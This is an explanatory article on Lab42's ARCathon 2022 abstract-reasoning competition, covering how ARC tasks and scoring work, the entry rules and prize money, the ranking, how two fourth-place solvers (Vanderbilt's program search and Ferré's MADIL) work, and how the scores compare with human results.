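# ARCathon 2022: format, prizes and results of Lab42's first abstract-reasoning competition

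## The puzzles, the hidden test set and the scoring

ARCathon 2022 was a competition for computer programs that solve visual puzzles. Lab42, a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory in Davos, Switzerland, ran it with François Chollet, the Google researcher who had published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each team's program was tested on 100 puzzles the team had never seen. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (Ferré, 2023) reports that the winning program solved 6 of them.

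Lab42 opened on 1 July 2022 under the Mindfire foundation, whose founder and president is the technology entrepreneur Pascal Kaufmann, according to *Echtzeit-Daten als Grundlage einer neuen Künstlichen Intelligenz*, a September 2022 article by the Swiss industry association Swico. The foundation dates from 2017, and Mindfire's *AI for science* gives its purpose as developing human-level AI. In Academia Raetica's *How do we teach AI to think?* (2024), Lab42's research director, Rolf Pfister, called a solution to ARC another step towards human-level AI.

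The puzzles that decided the ARCathon came from Chollet's original corpus, which is now called ARC-AGI-1 because newer versions have followed it. However, in the press release that announced the laboratory in May, Lab42 (2022) invited people to an "ARC-2 Challenge". Lab42 held a second ARCathon in 2023, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on the newest version.

### What Chollet wanted to measure

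In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers measure the wrong thing when they compare programs, as they usually do, by their skill at tasks such as playing chess or labeling photographs. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can fairly infer that they have a general ability to learn. We can't infer this about a program, because its developers can write the knowledge in by hand or train it on as many games as they like. In Chollet's word, they can "buy" any level of skill this way without the program being any good at learning.

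Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The calculation includes the skill reached, the system's prior knowledge, the amount of experience it needed, and how much the new tasks differ from anything it had encountered before. If two systems reach the same level of skill with the same experience, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent.

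ARC tries to put this into practice by giving solvers new tasks and little experience of each. Each puzzle, or task, has its own rule and comes with a few solved examples. These examples are the only task-specific experience a solver gets, and the skill to acquire is the rule behind them. *PotARCin* (2026), a later study of ARC, points out that "skill acquisition" here refers to what happens within a single task, not to a long course of training.

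The starting knowledge is supposed to be what every human has. Chollet drew on developmental psychology, where "core knowledge" means the basic understanding of the world that people seem to have innately, and listed four kinds that ARC assumes:

- **Objects.** Cells that touch or share a colour can form a thing. The thing persists when something else covers part of it, and it can push or stop another thing on contact.
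- **Goals.** Some pairs of grids make most sense as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way round an obstacle.
- **Numbers.** A solver may have to count, compare, sort, add or subtract, with quantities below about ten.
- **Geometry and topology.** This covers lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling and copying, as well as the difference between inside and outside.

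ARC uses no language, no pictures of real objects and no facts that require schooling. Chollet admitted that psychologists have not settled what innate knowledge consists of, so his list of it is a best guess.

An ARC score is the fraction of tasks solved. Unlike Chollet's measure of intelligence, it includes no deduction for the knowledge a team builds into its program, which can be extensive. Ferré, who entered the ARCathon, noted that it is tempting to keep adding ready-made grid operations, and that each addition makes the system less intelligent by Chollet's measure. The test limits this only indirectly, by using tasks that the developers could not prepare for.

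### What a task looks like

A task consists of demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs. Tasks have 3.3 demonstration pairs on average. The solver sees all the pairs and the test inputs, and has to produce the missing test outputs. Most tasks have one test input, and a few have two or three.

The grids are rectangles of coloured cells, from a single cell up to 30 by 30, in ten possible colours. The median height is 9 cells and the median width is 10. Grids within a task can differ in size, and an output can be larger or smaller than its input. The solver is not told the output's size, so it must work out the height and width as well as the colour of each cell.

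In one of Ferré's examples, the solver must work out the size of the output as well as its colours. In the first demonstration pair, a two-by-two yellow square lies on top of a four-by-four red square, on a black background. The output grid is only four by four cells, and it shows a yellow field with a red square in the middle. The rule is to cut out the large square and swap the two colours, so the size of the output depends on the size of an object in the input. A program that assumes the input and output have the same dimensions cannot solve this task.

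### A worked example: filling with yellow

Swico chose a simpler task to explain the contest to its readers. The rule, in translation, is "fill with yellow the areas enclosed by green". On a grid of six by six cells, with dots for black, G for green and Y for yellow, a pair that follows this rule could look like this:

```
input            output

. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . G . . .      . . G . . .
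. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. . G . G .      . . G Y G .
. . . G . .      . . . G . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

The solver gets only the pairs, not the sentence. It can reason roughly as follows. The two grids are the same size, and the green cells haven't moved. Two black cells have turned yellow, and the rest have stayed black. Unlike the others, each of those two has green above, below, left and right of it, so no path of black cells leads from it to the edge. The solver can use other pairs, with larger and less regular outlines, to check whether the idea also holds for whole areas.

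Ainooson, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurodiversity-Inspired Solver for the Abstraction & Reasoning Corpus (ARC)*, describe how the program they entered in the ARCathon handles a task with this rule. The program first finds the eight enclosed patches in the test input. It then extracts the enclosed patches from the demonstration pairs, compares those in the inputs with those in the outputs, and detects that black has turned into yellow. Finally, it recolours the eight patches and draws them back onto the test input to produce its predicted output grid.

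That takes three instructions, but only because the team had already written an operation that finds enclosed patches. Without one, the code is much longer. Swico printed a hand-written Python function of about 25 lines for the task. The function adds a border of black cells around the grid and starts in a corner of that border, which must lie outside every green outline. From there it moves up, down, left and right through black cells, marking each one it reaches. When it can go no further, it removes the border and marks the green cells too. Any cells still unmarked must be enclosed, so the function paints them yellow.

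A person needs only one sentence to state the rule because people already know what "enclosed" means. The idea of inside and outside is on Chollet's list of core knowledge for this reason. The programmer has to spell it out, including details that the sentence skips. In the grid above, for instance, the green cells touch only at their corners, and the printed function treats them as a closed outline because it never moves diagonally. The function does only this one thing and would be useless for the task with the red and yellow squares.

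### Public tasks and secret tasks

The corpus has 1,000 tasks in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400 | Everyone, with solutions |
| Public evaluation set | 400 | Everyone, with solutions |
| Secret tasks | 200 | Only the organisers of tests and contests |

The evaluation set is the harder of the two public sets. The name "training set" is slightly misleading, since its tasks mostly train the developers. People can solve ARC tasks without practice. Each task has its own rule, so a program cannot learn the rules of the secret tasks by studying the public ones. Chollet thought of the training set as material for trying out a program, or as a mock exam.

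The ARCathon used 100 of the 200 secret tasks. According to Ferré (2025), in *MADIL*, every ARC contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100, beginning with the one on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the later contests, introduced the other 100 in mid-2024 as its "semi-private" set for testing commercial models.

A patient team could write a function like the one for yellow areas for each of the 800 public tasks and add a few lines to recognise which task is which, or write a program that just stores the 800 published answers. Either program would score 100 percent on both public sets but zero on tasks whose rules its developers had not seen, because all the intelligence involved would be theirs. Chollet therefore required that neither the program nor its developers know anything about the test tasks in advance, which a contest can enforce only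 by keeping those tasks hidden.

A hidden test set matters even when developers don't cheat. Ainooson and colleagues designed their grid operations by studying the training set and deliberately didn't look at the evaluation set. Their program solved less than half as many evaluation tasks as training tasks, although the two sets are the same size. Part of that drop must come from the evaluation tasks being harder, but part probably comes from operations that were fitted to the training tasks. Testing the program only on familiar tasks would not have revealed this problem.

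Hidden tasks do not rule out every shortcut. Chollet worried that 1,000 tasks might overlap in their ideas, so that some unintelligent trick could solve many of them at once. He saw public contests on the secret tasks partly as a way to find out, because competitors would soon discover any such trick. Reusing the same 100 tasks every year leaks a little information about them with each score a team gets back, but it has the clear benefit of testing programs from different years on the same tasks.

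### How a program earns a point

A prediction is correct only if it matches the expected grid exactly, in size and in the colour of every cell. A program that fills only one of the two enclosed cells in the six-by-six example fails, even though 35 of its 36 cells are right. If a task has several test grids, Chollet's rule requires a program to solve all of them to get any credit.

Giving credit for single cells would be worse, because it would reward programs that had understood nothing. In the same example, a program that returned the input unchanged would get 34 of 36 cells right, or 94 percent. Exact matching also makes lucky guesses practically impossible, because even if a solver knows that the answer is six by six, ten colours allow 10<sup>36</sup> different grids. But it is a coarse measure, as Chollet conceded. A program that found the rule but got one cell wrong receives the same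 zero as a program that returned nonsense.

A solver may submit three predictions for each test grid, and only one has to be correct. Chollet's reasons were that a task may be slightly ambiguous and that a person may make a mistake when filling in the answer. Only the ambiguity is relevant to programs. For example, if all the green outlines in the demonstration pairs were solid, but the test grid contained one whose cells met only at the corners, the pairs would not show whether that outline encloses anything. A program could then submit one grid for each reading, but three attempts are of little use to a program that has no idea of the rule.

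ARCathon entrants could make up to three predictions, and any missed cell meant failure. *A Neurodiversity-Inspired Solver* describes these rules from an entrant's perspective. They match those of the 2020 contest, for which *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), a study that built its own set of ARC-style tasks, reports 100 hidden tasks and three predictions per test input. Ferré also gives the rule as an exact match within three attempts, and says the limit fell to two with ARC Prize, which held its first contest in 2024.

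## Entry rules, submission and prize money

Lab42 issued two calls for entrants in 2022, one in May for the ARC-2 Challenge and one at the end of the summer for the ARCathon.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2022 | Lab42 announces the ARC-2 Challenge |
| 1 July 2022 | Lab42 opens; registration for the ARC-2 Challenge closes |
| 1 September 2022 | The ARCathon opens to teams |
| End of 2022 | Planned date for the results and the award ceremony |
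| 19 January 2023 | Lab42 names the winners |
| Early 2023 | Lab42 launches ARCathon II |

### The ARC-2 Challenge and the ARCathon

Lab42 timed its May press release for the World Economic Forum in Davos and addressed it to "AI enthusiasts from all over the world". The release didn't mention an ARCathon. ARC 2 and the ARCathon were probably separate projects, because ARC 2 was to be a new set of puzzles that did not yet exist.

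Lab42's 2023 page *What is ARC?* describes the plan for ARC 2, a new set of tasks that members of the public would create in an online editor. Chollet had made the original tasks alone, and some types, such as filling an empty patch in a patterned grid, appeared more than once. Occasionally the same type appeared in different parts of the corpus, the kind of overlap Chollet had worried about in 2019. In ARC 2, no type would occur twice. Once the set was ready, Chollet and Lab42 meant to hold a yearly contest on it until a program solved more than 90 percent of the hidden tasks.

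The ARCathon used Chollet's original tasks, so it could go ahead at once. In September 2022, Swico wrote that teams would write programs for the ARCathon, while Lab42 wanted the public to create thousands of further tasks by the end of the year, with separate prizes. The task-creation effort took longer than planned. Davoser Zeitung's *Lab42* (2023), a local newspaper report on the results, still described extending ARC as the laboratory's next step in January 2023. It is unclear what happened to the people who had registered for the ARC-2 Challenge by July.

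According to ARC Prize's history of the ARC contests, ARCathon 2022 was the first global competition built around ARC and drew 118 teams from 47 countries. One participant, Ferré, works in Rennes, France. Swico, however, called it a "Switzerland-wide" contest between organisations, and Lab42 hoped for hundreds of teams from every Swiss industry. Teams could register on behalf of a company, a school or a single class.

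The simplest explanation is that Swico, an association of Swiss companies, passed on the version of the invitation meant for its members. Lab42 may instead have started with a Swiss contest and opened it to other countries during the autumn. Either way, entrants did not have to be Swiss.

### Who could enter

Entry was free. According to the conditions Swico printed, teams were to have two to five members, as varied as possible. At least one member had to be able to turn the team's ideas into code, but Lab42 offered to provide the programming for teams with a promising idea and no programmer.

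That offer fits Lab42's view of the problem. Kaufmann, its founder, told Swico that the usual machine-learning methods had been shown not to work on ARC, and that he expected most from creative people of different disciplines without preconceptions about the puzzles. A psychologist or puzzle designer might have a good idea about how people find the rule in a grid, and Lab42 did not want to miss it because they had no one to program it. It is unclear whether any team took up the offer.

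Lab42 seems to have accepted one-person entries despite the two-person minimum, at least from outside the Swiss contest between organisations. According to Davoser Zeitung, first place went to a student at ETH Zurich and third place to a Danish iOS developer. Second place went to a company, Mirus Software of Davos. Ferré entered under the team name MADIL and is the only author of the paper about the program. This evidence is not conclusive, because a newspaper might name one person and leave out the teammates.

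### How teams submitted their programs

Teams submitted program code rather than finished answers, and could do so at any time. Lab42 ran the tests and published the best solution rates. *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a collection of links kept by ARC enthusiasts, lists a Lab42 leaderboard that covers 2022 to 2024.

Testing at any time is convenient for entrants, but repeated submissions leak more information about the hidden tasks through the returned scores. Suppose a program solves two hidden tasks, its author adds an operation for mirroring grids, and the next version solves three. The author now knows that mirroring probably helps with one of the hidden tasks. After enough rounds, the program starts to overfit the hidden tasks.

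The 2025 competition described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) dealt with this by running each submission on two sets of 120 hidden tasks. Teams saw their score on only one set during the contest, and the other set decided the final ranking. ARCathon 2022 had only one hidden set, but its scores were so low that nobody can have gained much from tuning a program this way.

The code deadline, the required file format or programming language, and any limits on computing time and internet access are not known. Swico said only that results would come at the end of the year.

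The computing limit matters most for comparing scores. Most ARC programs of the time relied on program search, generating many candidate programs and keeping those that reproduced the demonstration pairs. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) point out in *ARC Prize 2024* that a search can always score higher with more computing power, so a score reflects both the method and its computing budget. They estimated that one existing method could reach 85 percent if it generated and tested about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks.

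In the 2024 contest, a program had to finish the 100 hidden tasks in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, with no internet connection. The internet ban also keeps the tasks secret, because a program that consults an online AI model sends them to the company that runs the model.

Still, a missing limit may distort the 2022 scores less than this argument suggests. On a second leaderboard in 2024, Chollet and colleagues allowed about 1,000 times as much computing power, and the best score there was close to the best in the main contest. The entrants used different methods and faced different hidden tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. Ferré offers more direct evidence from one ARCathon program. Ferré, rather than the contest, limited it to 60 seconds to learn each task and 10 more to simplify what it had learned, which comes to just under two hours for 100 tasks. The program solved no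 more tasks when it had 120 seconds to learn each one, so its method, rather than the time allowed, limited its score.

### The open-source rule

Promising algorithms from the ARCathon were to belong to the public, and Lab42 would release them as open source. This condition was significant for companies, which could not expect to keep a winning program to themselves. Swico argued that firms that took part would develop their staff, learn about the state of AI research and find inspiration for future products.

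It is hard to tell how strictly Lab42 applied the rule, since "promising" is vague. Code by Ferré and by the winner, Michael Hodel, is public. But when Ferré compared programs in 2023, he complained that the papers on rival methods did not provide their code, and one of those papers was by Ainooson and colleagues, who had also entered the ARCathon. Probably either the rule did not require every entrant to publish code or Lab42 did not enforce it on all of them.

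ARC Prize later applied the same principle to its prize money. Under its 2024 rules, only teams that published their solutions could win. MindsAI had the highest score but chose to keep its program private, so it got no prize. It is unclear whether a team could have lost an ARCathon prize this way.

### The prize money

ARCathon 2022 offered $100,000 in prizes, according to Chollet and colleagues, five times the $20,000 offered in the 2020 Kaggle contest. *ARC-AGI-3* repeats the $100,000 figure, but both reports come from ARC Prize, which Chollet later co-founded, so the second adds little confirmation. Still, Chollet was a host of the ARCathon and should know the amount.

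It is unclear what currency the prize money was originally in, whether it was divided into fixed awards and a grand prize, what the condition for a grand prize was, whether anyone met it, and how much Lab42 paid out.

The $100,000 therefore cannot be treated as the amount paid to the winner, or even to the winners together. Prize pools for hard problems often consist mostly of money that nobody is expected to win soon. For example, the ARC Prize 2024 report lists $725,000 in prizes, of which $600,000 depended on a program reaching 85 percent. None did, and the organisers paid out about $125,000, roughly a sixth of the total. If Lab42 divided its prizes in a similar way, most of the $100,000 was not paid out.

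The best teams probably won some cash regardless of their scores. Swico wrote that the best solution rates would qualify for "interesting prizes". *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*, published by Swissinfo in early 2023, says that the participants whose programs solved the most ARC tasks won cash prizes. Neither source mentions a minimum score, but the Swissinfo article appeared just after the launch of ARCathon II and doesn't specify which of the two contests it means.

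### Three thresholds from other places

Three percentages appear in accounts of Lab42 and the ARC contests, and a reader could easily take any of them for the missing condition on the 2022 prize money. Each had a different purpose:

| Threshold | Where it applied | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| At least 42% | ARCathon 2022, on 100 original tasks | Lab42's stated aim for a new record |
| Over 90% | Planned yearly contest, on new ARC 2 tasks | Goal at which the contest would end |
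| At least 85% | ARC Prize, from 2024 | Condition for the grand prize |

Lab42 wanted the ARCathon to raise the record from 29 percent to at least 42 percent, a target presumably inspired in part by the laboratory's name. Kaufmann told Swico that this would be an important leap forward for Switzerland in the global AI race. Swico did not connect the figure to any payment. Reaching 42 percent was not required to win, since the winner solved 6 of the 100 tasks.

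The contest with the 90 percent goal did not take place as planned. ARC Prize ran the competition on ARC-AGI-2, a second set of ARC tasks released in March 2025. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* gives 85 percent as the condition for the $700,000 grand prize.

The 85 percent prize condition is first documented for ARC Prize's 2024 contest, two years after the ARCathon. It is the condition most easily mistaken for a 2022 rule, because ARC Prize applied it to the same 100 hidden tasks that the ARCathon had used. The number was also already familiar at Lab42, and Davoser Zeitung gave it as the share of ARC tasks that people solve on average.

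No one reached the 85 percent needed for the grand prize in 2024 or 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the 2026 grand prize would go to the top score even if it fell short, because this was the last year of the contest on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The organisers did not need this exception, because four teams passed 85 percent in the results published on 4 December 2026, and the best, Yi-Chia Chen's, reached 91.25 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

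### The award in Davos

Lab42 planned to present the results by the end of 2022 but named the winners on 19 January 2023, when the World Economic Forum was again meeting in Davos. According to ARC Prize, Hodel received a trophy there at the Swiss Global AI Awards. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was the main guest and accepted an award at the same event. ZHAW's *Global Swiss AI Award presented to Demis Hassabis, CEO of DeepMind* reports that around 50 people from AI, politics and research attended the event in the historic town hall.

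Swissinfo reported that successful participants could also expect an invitation to stay in Davos and contribute to the laboratory's research. The invitation was as much a way to recruit as a reward, since Lab42 used its contests to find talented people and connect them with one another. The laboratory employed about a dozen researchers and was funded by donations from Swiss cantons, the town of Davos, banks and other backers. A few weeks of a strong entrant's time may have been more useful to a laboratory of that size than the winning program.

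In May 2022 Lab42 promised to engrave the names of the most successful participants in the ARC-2 Challenge in stone in the Swiss Alps. This reward probably did not apply to the ARCathon. *What is ARC?* repeats the promise for the planned ARC 2 contest, along with prize money and a trip to Davos, and introduces the engraving with the words "this time", which implies that earlier contests did not offer it. It is not established whether Lab42 engraved any names for ARCathon 2022.

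## The ranking and how the entries worked

Michael Hodel won with a program that solved 6 of the 100 hidden tasks. Davoser Zeitung reports that 118 teams registered, but some may never have submitted a working program.

| Place | Entrant | Hidden tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michael Hodel, ETH Zurich (listed as "pablo") | 6 |
| 2 | Mirus Software, Davos | Not known |
| 3 | A Danish iOS developer | Not known |
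| 4 (tied) | James Ainooson and colleagues, Vanderbilt University | 2 |
| 4 (tied) | Sébastien Ferré, Rennes (team MADIL) | 2 |

Ferré lists the winning entry as "pablo", with 6 tasks, while ARC Prize names Hodel as the winner. The two are almost certainly the same entrant, since *Awesome ARC* also credits Hodel with 6 hidden tasks.

If Lab42 ranked the teams only by tasks solved, the second- and third-place teams each solved 3 to 6 tasks. The third-place team may therefore have solved only one more task than the fourth.

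Some scores in *Awesome ARC* don't match this ranking. It lists 3 solved tasks for Ferré instead of 2, and 8 for the programmer Simon Strandgaard, more than the winner solved. The list collects programs from several years, so these scores probably come from later versions.

### The winning program

No available account describes how Hodel's 2022 program worked. Hodel is better known for arc-dsl, a domain-specific language (DSL), which is a small programming language made for one kind of problem, here changing grids. According to ARC Prize, Hodel developed arc-dsl after winning the contest, although *Awesome ARC* puts the score of 6 next to it.

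The published code could not have won by itself. It contains solutions to the 400 public training tasks. In *arc-dsl*, a web page about the code, Santilli found only the language and hand-written solutions, with no apparent program search. Without a search or something similar, the code cannot solve tasks Hodel had not seen. Hodel may have used an early form of the language with a search in 2022, but that is a guess.

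Davoser Zeitung reports that after the contest, Lab42 and Hodel, the winner, together passed 30 percent by combining existing programs. That score is much higher than the winning entry's, but it is weak evidence of how well the entry itself worked.

The two programs that tied for fourth place are much better documented. They solved the same number of hidden tasks with very different methods.

### The Vanderbilt entry: searching for a short program

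Vanderbilt University credits its entry mainly to the doctoral student James Ainooson, with help from three others. The team wrote its own DSL, the Visual Imagery Reasoning Language. It took inspiration from studies of autistic people, some of whom rely unusually heavily on mental images to solve visual puzzles. So the language works directly on pictures, with instructions such as "rotate", "recolour" or "find the enclosed patches".

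The October 2023 version of the paper by Ainooson and colleagues describes 76 operations. Of these, 51 are low-level and do one fixed thing, such as trimming a grid. The other 25 are high-level and work out some of the details from the demonstration pairs.

"Attract" is a high-level operation. In one public task a red object moves towards a blue block, and in another some scattered stones move towards a red block. The same one-line program solves both, because the operation determines from the example pairs what moves and what attracts it. This keeps programs short, but much of the reasoning then takes place inside operations that the team wrote by hand.

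When a high-level operation comes after other instructions, the program has already changed the test grid, so the grid no longer resembles those in the demonstration pairs. The system therefore applies the earlier instructions to the pairs as well. In the task with the yellow areas, this lets the program compare enclosed patches with other enclosed patches instead of with whole grids.

The search starts with an empty program and adds one instruction at a time, trying every operation that the grammar allows. Even if each operation could be used in only one way, 76 operations would give 5,776 possible programs of two instructions and 438,976 of three. According to Ferré, the best results in an earlier version of the Vanderbilt paper came from a search limited to three instructions.

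The system runs each program on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. A program becomes a candidate if it reproduces at least one output exactly. A candidate that reproduces only one output out of three has probably not found the rule, but the system later takes into account how many each candidate got right. The search ends after 200 candidates or 700 seconds.

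To save time, the team removed programs that were unlikely to add anything:

- **Same steps in a different order.** If two instructions don't depend on each other, swapping them changes nothing. The system puts the instructions of every program into a standard order so that it can recognise such duplicates.
- **Unused results.** If an instruction produces something that no later instruction uses soon afterwards, the system drops the program. In the best configuration, "soon" meant within two instructions.
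- **Repeated use of the input.** The system drops programs that go back to the original grid after the first instruction.

Taken literally, the last rule would discard the team's own three-instruction program for the yellow areas, whose final step draws the recoloured patches onto the original input. The configuration that solved the most public tasks still included the rule, so the time it saved presumably outweighed the loss of such programs.

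Finally, the system has to choose three answers from up to 200 candidate programs. It runs all the candidates on the test input and groups them by their output. From each group it picks the program that reproduced the most pairs, preferring shorter programs, and then submits the answers of the three best groups. This ensures three different answers, so it works better than taking the three best programs, which could waste attempts because different programs often produce the same grid.

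The team had also tried a less exhaustive search, in which the system chose each new instruction according to how often it followed the previous one in hand-written solutions. With only about 150 such solutions to learn from, this didn't work well.

### Ferré's entry: describing the grids

Ferré's program, MADIL, searches for two descriptions rather than a sequence of changes. One describes the input grids, and the other describes the output grids by referring back to the input. Ferré chose this approach because people tend to explain ARC tasks by first saying what is in the input and then how to make the output from it.

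The descriptions consist of objects with properties such as size, colour and position. A property can have a fixed value, such as "black", or be unknown, meaning it varies from grid to grid. In the output description, a property can also refer to an object in the input or be calculated from such objects.

To choose between descriptions, MADIL uses the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model of some data is the one that compresses it most. It measures the total length in bits:

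*L*(*M*, *D*) = *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

*M* is the model, meaning the two descriptions, and *D* is the set of demonstration pairs. *L*(*M*) is the length of the model. *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of the extra information needed to reconstruct the grids exactly, including the values of the unknown properties and a correction for every cell the model gets wrong.

The two terms trade off against each other. A vague model is short but needs a lot of extra information, while one that lists every cell needs none but is very long. A model that captures the rule keeps the sum low.

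With only about three pairs per task, a detailed model would seldom save enough bits on the pairs to offset its own length, so MADIL counts each pair ten times. With three pairs, a detail that adds 20 bits to the model is then worthwhile if it saves more than two-thirds of a bit per pair.

### A worked example: task b94a9452

Ferré's main example is task b94a9452, which has a yellow square on a red square. MADIL starts with a model in which both grids are completely unknown. At each step it tries many small refinements and keeps the one that shortens the total most.

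The table shows how it learns the task. The last column gives a normalised length, which is the sum of the input part's length relative to its starting value and the same ratio for the output part, so it starts at 2. Without this adjustment, large input grids could outweigh small output grids.

| Step | Refinement | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both grids are unknown | 2.000 |
| 1 | The input has a background, with room for objects | 1.117 |
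| 2 | So does the output | 0.272 |
| 3 | The input contains a rectangle (the large square) | 0.179 |
| 4 | The output contains a rectangle | 0.101 |
| 5 | The output grid is as large as the large input square | 0.079 |
| 6 | A second rectangle (the small square) lies on top of the large one | 0.070 |
| 7 | The output rectangle is the small square in the large square's colour | 0.045 |
| 8 | The output background has the small square's colour | 0.032 |
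| 9 | The output rectangle's position is the small square's position minus the large square's | 0.020 |
| 10–12 | Both input rectangles are solid, and the input background is black | 0.019 |

Step 9 is the least obvious. Counting from zero, the large square's top left corner in the first pair is in row 1, column 3, and the small square's is in row 2, column 4. Subtracting the first position from the second gives row 1, column 1. The red square has to go there in the four-by-four output because the output is a cut-out of the large square.

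The finished model is 168.7 bits long. The input grids need another 2,355.2 bits because the model doesn't determine the sizes, colours and positions of the squares. Without the tenfold counting, that is 78.5 bits for each of the three grids. The output grids need 0 bits because the model and the input fully determine them, which lets MADIL predict the missing test output.

MADIL then simplifies the input description, since a detail that is true of every demonstration input may not hold in the test. If all the demonstration inputs were 10 cells high, for example, a model that required this height would reject a test grid 12 cells high. In this task, the simplification removes exactly the details from steps 10 to 12. The test didn't require this, but the model would now also work with a cross on a blue background.

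This way of searching has a big advantage over Vanderbilt's because it can build on partly correct results. The Vanderbilt system checks only for exact matches, so it rejects a program that gets just a few cells of an output grid wrong. MADIL can keep a partly correct description that is shorter than the previous one and refine it. On the training tasks it made 19 refinements on average and up to 57, far more than the three instructions an exhaustive search could reach.

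It was also fast, averaging 4.6 seconds per training task solved. For the Vanderbilt program, Ferré gives an average of 179 seconds in one place and about 700 in another. The larger figure is probably the time limit.

MADIL has the disadvantage of committing to the best refinement at each step and never going back. Keeping three alternatives open at each step didn't solve any more tasks. But in 2025 Ferré replaced MADIL's search method with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores different sequences of refinements, and presented the change as an improvement.

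MADIL's vocabulary was also limited. In 2022 it allowed only one colour per object and had no way to express relations such as "next to".

### From public to hidden tasks

Both programs did far better on the public training set than on the hidden tasks:

| Program | Public training (400) | Public evaluation (400) | Hidden (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADIL | 96 (24%) | 23 (5.75%) | 2 (2%) |
| Vanderbilt, earlier paper version | 104 (26%) | 26 (6.5%) | 2 (2%) |
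| Vanderbilt, October 2023 version | 111 (27.75%) | 45 (11.25%) | Not known |

Ferré took the earlier Vanderbilt figures from a version of the paper in which the program had 52 operations, while the October 2023 version has 76. The later paper still reports the team's fourth place from 2022, but it would be wrong to treat 45 evaluation tasks and 2 hidden tasks as results of the same program. Even the 52-operation program may differ from the one Lab42 tested.

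The fall from training to evaluation tasks is too large to be due to chance. According to Ferré's figures, most of it occurred because MADIL less often found a model that fitted all the demonstration pairs. It found one for 102 training tasks but only 32 evaluation tasks. These models usually gave the right test answer, in 94 of the 102 training tasks and 23 of the 32 evaluation tasks. MADIL therefore failed much more often by finding no rule than by learning a wrong one. We would expect this if the evaluation tasks require ideas that MADIL's objects and functions can't express, or more complicated combinations of those objects and functions.

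Ferré concluded that the hidden tasks seem even harder than the evaluation tasks. That is probably right, but the evidence from these two programs is fairly weak. If MADIL had a 5.75 percent chance of solving each hidden task, as on the evaluation set, it would still solve 2 or fewer about 7 percent of the time. For the earlier Vanderbilt version, the figure is about 4 percent. The two results also aren't independent evidence, because both programs faced the same 100 tasks.

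### How much a difference of four tasks means

Hodel's program clearly outperformed the two in fourth place on the 100 tasks that Lab42 used. That is enough to decide the winner of a contest, but it doesn't show whether the program would also do better on other tasks of the same kind.

We can estimate the uncertainty with a Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small counts. If a program solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the approximate 95 percent interval is:

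```
p + z²/2n  ±  z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
----------------------------------------     with z = 1.96
               1 + z²/n
```

This gives a range of 2.8 to 12.5 percent for 6 tasks out of 100, and 0.6 to 7.0 percent for 2 out of 100. The ranges overlap a lot, so a program with a true rate of 5 percent could plausibly have finished first or fourth.

Comparing the two programs directly is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap, since overlap doesn't prove that they are equally good. Both programs faced the same tasks, so only the tasks that one solved and the other didn't can show a difference between them. If the programs were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to have been solved by either. If MADIL's 2 tasks were among Hodel's 6, there are four such tasks, all solved by Hodel's program, and a split this one-sided, in favour of either program,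 would happen by chance one time in eight. If the programs had no solved task in common, a split of 6 to 2 or worse, in either direction, would happen about 29 percent of the time. Neither result is strong evidence that Hodel's method was better in general.

These calculations assume that the 100 tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, which isn't quite true because some types of task recur in the corpus. A program that solves one task of a repeated type will probably solve the others too, so the 100 tasks may provide less information than 100 independent ones, and the true uncertainty may be larger.

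Hodel's score is also biased upward, which the interval doesn't account for. The best score among many entrants is usually partly due to luck, because a program that happens to suit the chosen tasks is more likely to come first. On a new set of equally hard tasks, the winning program would probably have solved slightly fewer than 6 in 100.

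## How the scores compare with people and with other programs

Hodel's winning score of 6 percent was low compared with both people and older programs. Two people had solved almost all of the hidden tasks, and a program from 2020 had solved about 20 percent of them.

### Human scores on ARC

The only known human scores on the hidden tasks are 97 and 98 percent, from two people Chollet and colleagues do not name. The two failed on different tasks, so together they solved all 100. It is unclear how long they took or how many attempts they had.

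*ARC-AGI-2* states that there is no official human score for the hidden tasks under consistent conditions, and that highly intelligent people can solve over 97 percent of the original ARC tasks without much effort. The two testers were therefore probably better than average.

In publicity for Lab42, Swico wrote in 2022 that most people can solve 80 to 100 percent of ARC, but didn't name a study. The best evidence came two years later, when LeGris, Vong and colleagues at New York University tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks for *H-ARC* (2024). They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most participants got five random tasks, with three attempts at each.

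| Who | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Two testers | Hidden (100) | 97% and 98% |
| The same two together | Hidden (100) | 100% |
| Crowd workers, on average | Public training (400) | 76.2% |
| Crowd workers, on average | Public evaluation (400) | 64.2% |
| At least one of about ten crowd workers | All public tasks (800) | 98.8% |
| ARCathon winner | Hidden (100) | 6% |

The averages are somewhat uncertain because many participants dropped out, including 242 of the 946 who worked on evaluation tasks. The evaluation average would be 55.9 percent if those 242 had failed all their remaining tasks, and 68.9 percent if they had solved them all.

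People also had an advantage over the ARCathon programs. The website showed them when an answer was wrong, so they could reconsider before trying again. On their first attempts alone, they solved 47.8 percent of the evaluation tasks.

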